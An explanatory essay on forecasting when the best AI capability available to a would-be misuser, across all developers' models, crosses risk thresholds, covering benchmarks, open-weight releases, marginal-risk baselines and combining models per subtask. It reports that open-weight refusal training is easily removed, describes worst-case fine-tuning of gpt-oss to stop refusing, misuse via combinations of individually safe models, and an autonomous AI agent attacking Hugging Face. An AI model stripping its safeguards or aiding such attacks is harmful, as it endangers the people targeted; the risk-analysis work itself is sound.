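# Forecasting the best AI capability available to a misuser across all models

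## Capability thresholds, forecasts and access to AI models

To prepare defences in time, developers, governments and independent researchers forecast when AI models will be able to give serious help to someone who wants to cause harm, for example by attacking computer networks. Developers mostly forecast the capabilities of their own models. But a person who wants to misuse AI can choose among models from different developers, because companies in several countries sell access to capable models or give them away.

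### Benchmarks and capability thresholds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way, and a model's score is usually the share it completes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from many developers, has a benchmark of short cybersecurity exercises. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026) uses 70 of these exercises, grouped by how much experience a person would need to complete them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice with roughly one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt.

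A model's score depends on the test conditions, including the number of attempts and the token limit. Better supporting software can also raise the score considerably. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024, the best such software from outside developers added almost 40% to the average success rate on a software engineering benchmark, compared with the strongest model in a minimal set-up. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what users may later get out of it.

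A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which someone judges that an AI model adds serious risk of harm. For example, a government might set a hypothetical threshold at completing half of AISI's practitioner-level exercises, which a model that completes 55% of them would exceed. Developers mostly state their real thresholds in words. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes them as the "if" in an if-then rule: if a model has the stated ability, its developer assesses the danger more closely and adds protections before going further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has levels named High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and for a Critical model it must also reduce them during development,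 whether or not it plans a release.

Benchmark scores do not correspond exactly to thresholds defined in words. OpenAI uses benchmark results as proxies. Some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has, and the company makes its final decision by judging all the evidence, including tests by human experts. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. This is a weaker finding than showing that Astra had the ability. A cautious developer may therefore treat a model as having crossed a threshold some time before anyone can show that it has.

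### Forecasting a crossing date

The crossing date is the first date on which a model, or any model in a given set, reaches a capability threshold. The simplest way to forecast it is to fit a line or curve to past results over time and extend it until it meets the threshold.

AISI's work on cyber skills supplies realistic numbers. AISI measures a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. (The rate behind the figures below is 80%, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains.) If time horizons double every d months, then the wait until they grow from H to a threshold H* is

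d × log₂(H*/H) months.

If a hypothetical model has a horizon of one hour and the threshold is eight hours, the horizon must double three times to reach it. That would take 24 months with a doubling time of 8 months, or about 14 months with a doubling time of 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* reports that the institute estimated the longer doubling time in November 2025 and the shorter one in February 2026. Three months of new evidence would therefore have moved the forecast crossing date about ten months earlier. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

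So the method is only as reliable as the assumption that the past pace will continue. It also depends on which companies' results are plotted. A line through one company's models can differ in height and slope from a line through the best models of all companies, so the two will generally reach the same threshold on different dates.

### Closed and open-weight models

Who can use a model depends largely on how its developer releases it. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through services it controls, such as a website or a paid programming interface. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Open-weight models have weights that anyone can download, run and modify. The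 leading ones include models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.AI, which trail the best closed models by some months on measurements by AISI and the research group Epoch AI.

Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to stop a capable model from helping with harm. One is training the model to decline harmful requests. Most other safeguards operate outside the model. The developer can screen requests and answers with automatic filters, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, ban users, restrict who may sign up and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. These measures work only if requests pass through the developer's service. Once the weights are public, users can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see their requests. AISI points out that the developer then loses these options permanently.

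A model's training to decline requests is stored in its weights, but anyone who has the weights can often undo it easily. When AISI tested two leading open-weight models in 2026, their safeguards were barely an obstacle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also says that the risks of open-weight models spread irreversibly after release and that their safeguards are relatively easy to remove. It describes careful filtering of the training data as the protection that is currently hardest to remove. However, developers have to filter the data before release, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it later.

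Safeguards on closed models do not always hold. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system whose safeguards it has tested. But when a weakness is discovered, the developer of a closed model can fix it for all users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch to it, which a misuser has no reason to do.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, stress that nobody can reverse an open-weight release, though a company can open a closed model later. They also note that a single release reaches every kind of user at once, from people who only run ready-made software to teams with resources like the developer's, and that a skilled team can pass on an altered copy to people who could not have made it. They still see value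 in open weights, which let researchers examine a model directly and let hospitals or companies keep sensitive data on site.

Access can also change in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until then, whether someone could use GLM-5.3 depended on who they were and on the date.

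### What developers test and forecast

Each developer usually tests its own newest model against its own thresholds and forecasts when its next model will cross one. OpenAI's announcement about Astra is a typical test, and its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) is a typical forecast. Scores on "capture-the-flag" challenges, which are security puzzles with a hidden answer to find, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected this trend, which was based on two of its own models, to continue with its coming models, and planned as though each of them could reach the High threshold.

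Anthropic's approach was similar, at least in 2025. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a comparison of company policies, Anthropic informally predicted whether a model was likely to cross a threshold before the next round of testing. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models, must also make forecasts about their own models. They estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier "already reached by any of their existing models", and may draw on forecasts made together with other developers.

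A developer has good reasons to forecast the capabilities of its own models. It knows its own training plans far better than those of its rivals, and it can put safeguards only on what it builds. A forecast for a company's own models is the right tool for deciding what that company must do before it releases its next model.

Developers also take each other's models into account. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta compares a planned model with its own and outside models to anticipate what the new model will be able to do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, as of 2025 Microsoft considered how much a new model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to reconsider their safeguards if a competitor reached a similar capability without comparable protection. These provisions help a company judge or protect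 one of its own models, but they do not forecast when a model from any developer will first cross the threshold.

### The accessible frontier

The alternative is to track the best model that a given actor can access. A forecaster collects results for all developers' models, works out which models the actor could have used at each date, records the highest capability among them, and extends that series towards the threshold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has similar charts, with step lines showing the best result so far among the models tested. AISI does not present these charts as forecasts, and the best model it tested may not be the best one that a particular person could access.

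Three pieces of notation make the idea exact.

- A(a,t) is the accessible set: the models that actor a can actually use at date t.
- C(m) is the capability of model m, measured on a scale that is the same for all models.
- F(a,t) is the accessible frontier, the highest capability among the models in the actor's accessible set:

F(a,t) = max C(m) over all m in A(a,t).

The crossing date for actor a is then the first date on which F(a,t) reaches the threshold. C(m) stands for what the model can do, including tasks it would refuse. F(a,t) can therefore be higher than what a misuser would get in practice from a closed model with effective safeguards. The difference is likely to be small for an open-weight model, and Tse and colleagues recommend judging such a model by the most a well-resourced user could get from it through further training.

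This example uses three invented models and a capability threshold of 60 points. Birch is a closed model with a capability of 55, available to any paying customer from January. Alder is a closed model with a capability of 70, which its developer offers from March to vetted customers only. Cedar is an open-weight model with a capability of 62, and its weights become available in September. A security firm has passed the vetting for Alder. A private individual has not, but can open an ordinary account to use Birch. Both have the hardware to run Cedar. In October, Birch's developer bans the individual.

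| From | Models the firm can use | Firm's frontier | Models the individual can use | Individual's frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Birch | 55 | Birch | 55 |
| March | Alder, Birch | 70 | Birch | 55 |
| September | Alder, Birch, Cedar | 70 | Birch, Cedar | 62 |
| October | Alder, Birch, Cedar | 70 | Cedar | 62 |

The crossing date is March for the firm and September for the individual. Suppose Birch's developer correctly forecast that its own next model would cross the threshold the following January. By then, the firm would already have had access to a model above the threshold for ten months, and the individual for four.

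The ban in October does not change the individual's frontier, because Cedar is already the better model and no one can withdraw it. Withdrawing a closed model can lower a frontier, but only to the level of the next best model still available. If Alder's developer shut it down in November, the firm's frontier would drop from 70 to 62. A shutdown before September would have lowered it to 55, back below the threshold.

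## Why a misuser's options depend on the best model within reach

The argument for forecasting the accessible frontier has three steps:

1. Misusers can switch between models cheaply.
2. They choose the model that is most useful for what they want to do.
3. So the help they can get from AI depends on the best model they can access, whichever company made it.

### Do misusers switch?

Some misusers already use models from several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a report on accounts the company had banned, notes that OpenAI was increasingly disrupting actors who appeared to use multiple models. One covert influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for another company's video model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also confirmed it had disrupted an actor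 Anthropic had recently flagged.

Two more cases followed in autumn 2026. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker who spent about $5,000 on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, and whose AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at about 100 companies. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* reports that a group known as CyberCartel attacked more than 400 financial targets in Latin America with agents running on models from Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

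Investigators happened to catch these cases, so we can't infer from them what share of misusers switch. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) judge that switching is probably easy in most cases. They say that moving from a closed model to an open-weight one may be an exception, because it can require more computing power and more work to set up. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst whom Forlini quotes, agrees that open models may be harder to set up but says they cost less to use.

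In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face first asked a closed model to help with its defence, but the model's safeguards blocked the request, so the company switched to Z.AI's open-weight GLM 5.2. A misuser whose request is blocked has the same reason to switch. Price and habit also affect which model people choose, and someone with an easy task may be content with a weak one. But the argument holds as long as people turn to a stronger model when their task needs one.

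If a misuser's options depend on the best model within reach, gaining access to a weaker model changes nothing, while gaining access to a stronger one raises what the misuser can do. Even the best model's capability may be too low an estimate, because people can also combine models with different strengths.

### The earliest crossing date

Suppose that n developers offer models to a given actor, and that T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ are the dates on which each of them first offers one at or above the capability threshold. The crossing date for the whole set is then

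T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

Every accessible model is below the threshold until the first developer's model reaches it. The best accessible model therefore reaches the threshold on the same date as the first developer's model, and earlier than the models of developers that get there later.

This holds only if all the models are measured on the same scale and each is counted only from the day the actor can use it. A developer's internal model may well cross the threshold before any model the public can access does.

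When the dates are uncertain, the set's expected crossing date can be earlier than every developer's own. Say two developers are each equally likely to cross the threshold in 6 months or in 18, independently of each other. The expected wait for each is 12 months. But the set has to wait 18 months only if both are slow, which has a probability of one in four. Its expected wait is therefore

¾ × 6 + ¼ × 18 = 9 months.

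With four such developers, the expected wait for the first to cross the threshold falls to 6.75 months, while the earliest of their individual forecasts is still 12 months. This gap depends on how independent the developers are. If they always cross together, for example because they all rely on the same new chips, the expected wait is 12 months again. Real developers share many ideas and suppliers, so they probably fall between full independence and always crossing together.

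### What else limits a misuser

To do harm, a misuser needs skill, materials and intent as well as access to a capable model. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares an actor's resources and expertise to a ladder, and the point at which harm becomes feasible to a gate at some height. AI can add missing rungs, but often not all of them. In one study, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether people completed practical work with several stages. Such physical limits matter much less for cyber attacks, which take place entirely on computers.

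A crossing date marks when a certain level of AI help becomes available. Serious harm may follow much later or not at all, so it makes sense to set thresholds with particular actors and their other resources in mind. This uncertainty doesn't justify following only one developer, because a shortage of materials or skill limits a misuser whichever company's model they use.

A misuser may also not know which model is best. Williams and colleagues point out that information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public, and some people will use a famous model when a less famous one would help them more. The accessible frontier overstates the help these people will get. But anyone can read published comparisons or try several models, and a single well-informed misuser may be enough to cause the gravest harms. If 50 people each have an independent 5% chance of finding the best model,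 the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The typical misuser's choice matters more for harms that add up over many small incidents, such as ordinary fraud, so the frontier is a poorer guide to those harms.

Safeguards raise a harder objection. C(m) measures a closed model's nominal capability, which can be higher than its usable capability (what a given misuser can get from it). If safeguards reduce a closed model from 70 points to a usable 50, a misuser who can run an open-weight model at 62 will do better with the open-weight model.

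Forecasters rarely know exactly how much capability a safeguard withholds, but they can bound the date when the capability misusers can actually use crosses the threshold. The earliest date is when the first accessible model crosses it, which assumes that safeguards on closed models never work. The latest is when the first open-weight model crosses it, which assumes that those safeguards always work and that misusers can get the full capability out of open-weight models. Planning only for the latest date would be unwise, since AISI has found vulnerabilities in every safeguarded system it has tested.

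### Marginal risk and its baselines

The same reasoning affects decisions about releasing a model. If misusers can already get equally good help elsewhere, one more model of the same ability seems to make little difference. Marginal risk is the additional risk that a model creates compared with some baseline, while absolute risk is the total. In terms of capability alone, releasing model m at date t raises actor a's frontier by

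max(0, C(m) − F(a,t)).

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds of baseline. A static baseline is the state of the world at a fixed time, such as 2023. This gives a consistent standard, but it can handicap a careful company when others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and it ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. A dynamic baseline is whatever is available when the company makes its decision. It reflects current conditions, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up to a large one.

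Suppose the accessible frontier is at 55 points, the threshold is 60, and every company follows the rule that a release may add at most 3 points to what is already available. Three companies then release models at 57, 59 and 61 points, one after the other. Each release follows the rule because it adds only 2 points, but together they raise the frontier past the threshold. Measured against a static baseline of 55, the third model would add 6 points and break the rule.

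A developer's marginal risk can also be small when the total risk is very high. A reply to the forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. With two of them, the risk is 96%. The third raises it to 99.2%, so it could describe its own contribution as about three percentage points.

Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. Under its own conditions, before relaxing its safeguards because of a rival's model, OpenAI would have to confirm that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make such judgements reliably, since they often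 lack information about each other's capabilities and safeguards. They also warn that the least responsible company could set the standard for everyone.

Other industries also use comparisons, but usually to keep standards up. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. An airline could hardly persuade its regulator to let it cut back on safety because a competitor had more crashes.

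Forecasts could make matters worse if companies treated them as baselines. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the worry that if companies include competitors' expected future models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A company would then use a prediction that someone will cross a threshold next spring as an excuse to cross it.

Anthropic's policy shows how a company can report both overall and marginal risk. Its regular risk reports must now assess both, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If a decision to proceed relies partly on marginal risk, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Since February 2026, the policy has also separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the most advanced chemical and biological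 threats, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still gives as an example a comparison with a static baseline, a world that has only the best models of 2023.

Open-weight releases need particular care because a closed model in the baseline may later become unavailable. In the earlier example, Cedar added nothing to the security firm's frontier because the firm could already use Alder, a stronger closed model. But if Alder's developer later shut it down, only Cedar would keep the firm's frontier above the threshold. An open-weight model that adds nothing on the day of its release can therefore permanently raise the lowest level to which a frontier could fall. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related argument that developers should not justify open-weight releases only by comparing them with earlier ones, because nobody can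 effectively withdraw any of them.

### The gpt-oss comparison

OpenAI made a detailed comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first, about absolute risk, is whether a hostile actor could train the larger model further until it reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second, about marginal risk, is whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

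*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tested modified copies of gpt-oss before publishing it, because users can modify an open-weight model. They trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, and trained the model to stop refusing requests. They assumed a technically expert adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve gpt-oss but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

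In biology, the researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. They used a version of o3 without the usual refusals, to estimate the most that a misuser might get from it. The modified gpt-oss beat this version by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the rest. In a set of outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models. But when the researchers compared the ordinary gpt-oss with other open-weight models under similar conditions, at least one of them already scored at or near its level on most tests.

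Extra training helped little in cybersecurity. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3 on any test. On the hardest exercises, which simulate whole networks, every model scored zero without hints. Because o3 was the only baseline in these tests, they don't show how gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the modified model had not reached High in either area. The researchers judged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. Their results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

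The comparison probably made gpt-oss look riskier than it was, because the researchers didn't give the rival open-weight models the same extra training and so underestimated what a determined misuser could already get from them. On the other hand, gpt-oss might have performed better with better supporting software or more specialised data. The comparison also used o3 to represent a level of capability that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in biology. o3 was not the best closed model available in that field, since OpenAI had already released ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High.

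Wallace and colleagues caution that a series of open-weight releases could take the frontier to High or Critical without any single release making a clear jump, so they recommend looking at absolute as well as marginal risk. Comparisons as thorough as theirs are uncommon. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still failed to measure models systematically against existing alternatives.

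### When to forecast a single developer's models

A developer still needs to forecast its own models, because it can't infer from another company's progress when a particular model of its own will need safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum argues that tying protections to capability thresholds helps companies avoid investing too early or acting too late.

A developer's own forecast also matters for risks that arise inside the company. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. A model can do this work before the public has access to it, so someone tracking only the accessible frontier may get no warning. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful health advice, also depend on the particular model and how many people use it.

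The two kinds of forecast can therefore give different deadlines for different jobs. In the earlier example, a public agency preparing for misuse by private individuals had to be ready four months before Birch's developer needed safeguards for its next model.

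## Using a different model for each part of a task

The accessible frontier is the capability a misuser can reach by using only the best single model available to them. But most difficult tasks have several parts that need different skills, and the model with the highest overall score may not be the best at every part. A misuser who uses the best accessible model for each part can then achieve more than they could with any one model. The composite frontier is the capability they reach this way. The gap between the two frontiers depends mainly on how much the leading models' strengths differ.

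### Uneven capabilities

Researchers often call AI capabilities "jagged", meaning that a model does well on some tasks and badly on others that look just as hard. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper that the journal *Organization Science* published in March 2026. Their experiment gave some of 758 management consultants access to OpenAI's GPT-4. On 18 realistic tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work than those without it. On another task, which the researchers had expected to be beyond the model, consultants with GPT-4 were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution. The consultants knew this kind of work well, but they couldn't easily tell where the model would fail.

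That experiment involved only one model. Using several models helps only if they have different weaknesses, because switching models doesn't help with a subtask that every leading model fails.

There is some evidence that different developers' models have different strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated an overall capability for each of 179 models and used it to predict their benchmark scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests how well a model can identify where a picture was taken, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The researchers consider this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code, and Google DeepMind more for tasks that involve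 images.

Later Claude models have also been better at coding than their overall level suggests. Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into a single measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and calculates versions for particular fields. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a general ECI of 155 and a maths ECI of 160 does as well on maths benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have scored above their general level in software engineering and below it in maths. The gap in maths may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general level.

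The strongest models of autumn 2026 still had different strengths. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index in late October but led in only four of the nine evaluations. Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of it on coding, and models from at least three other developers did better on a test of long office tasks.

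By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first overall and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. But Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Astra ahead of Fable on scientific research workflows, building interactive 3D scenes and a preliminary robotics test. Gemini 4 Neon, which ranked third overall, scored 59 on coding and Fable scored 58, which Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) treats as a tie.

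### How often models guess

Leading models differ much more in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis measures this with a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong, partial and missing answers. On its test of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting.

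The model that guesses least may not get the most answers right. On the same test, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, compared with 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly, while Carbon answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 would therefore be the better choice for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible, but Carbon would suit someone who has to rely on every answer.

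Guessing is a particular problem in a task with several parts, because an unnoticed mistake can spoil every later part. If a model declines to answer, the user at least knows to try another one.

### How specialised are the models?

These differences are easy to overstate. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis of the scores behind the ECI, found that one dimension of general capability accounted for about half of the variation. The second dimension was only borderline significant. Claude models ranked highest on it, and high scores on it were associated with strong results on agentic tasks and weaker results in vision and advanced maths. The remaining variation looked like noise.

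However, that analysis covered both old and new models, and new models tend to be better at almost everything. A misuser chooses among the best models available at one time, which are much closer in general capability, so differences in their particular strengths probably matter more to that choice than they do in the full data.

Greg Burnham, who wrote the analysis, considers two explanations for the large general dimension. A single underlying ability may determine how well a model does at very different tasks. The composite frontier would then tend to stay close to the best single model. Alternatively, the abilities may be separate, and developers may improve them all at once because customers want them all. The gap between the composite frontier and the best single model would then depend on what each developer works on, and it could widen if developers pursued different customers. Burnham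 sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence that the abilities are separate.

### Calculating the composite frontier

Suppose that a task succeeds only if all its subtasks do, and that success at one subtask doesn't affect the chances at the others. Let p(m,s) be the probability that model m completes subtask s. For a given actor, m can be any model in the accessible set. The best single model then completes the whole task with probability

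max over m of [ ∏ₛ p(m,s) ],

where ∏ₛ means multiplying over all the subtasks. The composite completes it with probability

∏ₛ [ max over m of p(m,s) ].

In the first formula, the user chooses one model for the whole task. In the second, the user chooses again for each subtask.

This table applies the formulas to three invented models and three abstract subtasks.

| Model used | Subtask 1 | Subtask 2 | Subtask 3 | Average | Whole task |
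|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Best model for each subtask | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

If the capability threshold is a 0.5 chance of completing the whole task, each model alone is well below it, but the three used together are well above it.

The composite can't do worse than the best single model, because the user can choose that model for every subtask. The two perform equally well when one model is at least as good as the others at every subtask.

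### What an average hides

Average scores don't show whether one model is best at every subtask. Three other models could have the same averages as A, B and C but each be equally good at all three subtasks. The best of them would complete each subtask with probability 0.7, so switching models between subtasks wouldn't help. That model and the composite would both complete the whole task with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34. The composite of A, B and C reaches 0.73, even though a ranking by average score would look the same for both sets of models.

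Real indices can hide large differences in the same way. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights the hallucination rate at only 5% in the Intelligence Index. If a developer cut a model's rate from 59% to 4% and changed nothing else, the model's overall score would rise by less than three points.

An index may also leave out the field that matters most for a particular threat. The general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI adds 34 of them to calculate a separate Cyber ECI. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a Cyber ECI but no general one, so a forecaster who followed only the general index would have missed it. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. Such a model might not raise the accessible frontier on a general scale but still be the best choice for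 one subtask.

### Limits on what switching adds

The figure of 0.73 assumes that work passes perfectly from one model to the next. In practice, the next model may lack context that the previous one had, or the user may pass on a result in a form that the next model can't use. If each of the two hand-offs succeeds with probability 0.8, the composite's chance of completing the task falls to

0.73 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.47,

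which is below the threshold of 0.5. It is still much better than the 0.32 that model C achieves alone. To reach the threshold, each hand-off would have to succeed about 83% of the time. If hand-offs succeeded less than two-thirds of the time, the user would do best to stay with C throughout.

The invented models differ a lot, but small differences can also add up over a long task. Say a task has ten subtasks, and one model completes each with probability 0.9, which gives it about a 0.35 chance of completing the whole task. Another model is worse at the first five subtasks but completes each of the last five with probability 0.95. Switching to it halfway raises the overall chance to 0.46 if the hand-off always succeeds, but only to 0.37 if the hand-off succeeds 80% of the time.

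Switching models also helps less if the user can recognise a failed result and try again. If each subtask in the three-model example allows two independent attempts, Model C's chance of completing the whole task rises from 0.32 to 0.70, and the composite's rises from 0.73 to 0.97, ignoring hand-offs. All three models then exceed the threshold on their own, and the composite is only about 1.4 times as likely to succeed as C, down from more than twice as likely with one attempt.

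Finally, the user has to know which model is best at each subtask. Someone who chose one of the three models at random for each subtask, with a single attempt at each, would complete the whole task about 30% of the time even with perfect hand-offs, which is slightly worse than using C for everything. Published rankings help with broad fields such as coding, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* recommends choosing a model for the specific use when knowledge is important. But rankings can't cover every subtask, and the consultants' experience with GPT-4 suggests that even experts misjudge what a model can do.

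### Why a weaker release can matter

Access to a weaker model can make a large difference to someone who combines models, though it changes nothing for someone who uses one model at a time.

Suppose that model C comes out in January, A in April and B in July, and that hand-offs are perfect. C remains the best single model all year, so the accessible frontier for this task stays at 0.32, and a forecaster who tracked only the best single model would see no progress. The composite frontier also starts at 0.32, but it rises to 0.49 when A comes out and to 0.73 when B does. It therefore crosses the threshold of 0.5 in July, even though B is weaker overall than C.

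The marginal risk of A and B would also appear to be zero if their developers compared each model only with the best one already available. To measure what a release adds, they would have to compare the composite frontier with and without the new model. In this example, A adds 0.16 and B adds another 0.24.

The composite frontier depends on the actor's access, just as the accessible frontier does. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October, Google was offering it only to selected users, as Artificial Analysis noted. Other people couldn't yet use it, either alone or with another model.

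A forecaster could track the best accessible model for each subtask and combine the results, but this is difficult for real threats because it requires a list of the subtasks, comparable scores on each, and an estimate of how well hand-offs between models work. Without these, the best single model's chance of completing the whole task is still a lower bound on what a misuser could achieve by choosing models well. Combining the best models' results on each subtask and assuming perfect hand-offs gives an upper bound for a misuser who uses one model per subtask and attempts each subtask once.

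Testing models one at a time can also give a false sense of safety. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that combinations of models can enable misuse even when each model is safe on its own. They recommend that developers test combinations too, and keep doing so as long as a model is in use, because any new release could create new risks.

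## How much combining models adds in practice

In an invented example, using the best model for each subtask can more than double the chance of completing a task. Measured gains from combining models, mainly on mathematics, science and coding questions, range from a fraction of a percentage point to more than ten points. Much of the gain comes from trying again rather than from using a different model.

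### The pooled FrontierMath count

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original, very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (Epoch AI, 2025) counted how many of the 290 private problems in the benchmark's three easier tiers any model had ever solved. Together, 127 runs of models from several developers had solved 165 problems, or 57%, while the best single run had solved 29%.

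But the pool had up to 127 attempts at each problem, compared with one for the single run. It included repeated runs of two OpenAI systems, GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run, 39% in at least one of four runs, and 46% in at least one of 32. ChatGPT Agent solved 27% in one run and 49% in at least one of 16. Repeating ChatGPT Agent alone therefore accounts for 20 of the 28 points between the best single run and the whole pool. The other 111 runs, which included all the other developers' models, added the last 8 points.

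The models mostly solved the same problems. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved by at least two groups. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other group had. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it was the only system that could search the web. Its contribution may therefore reflect the value of web search more than the value of adding a second model.

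Each doubling of the number of runs also helped less than the one before. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50% no matter how many runs it had, and the whole pool below 70%. GPT-5 solved none of ten unsolved problems when Epoch AI gave it another 100 attempts at each.

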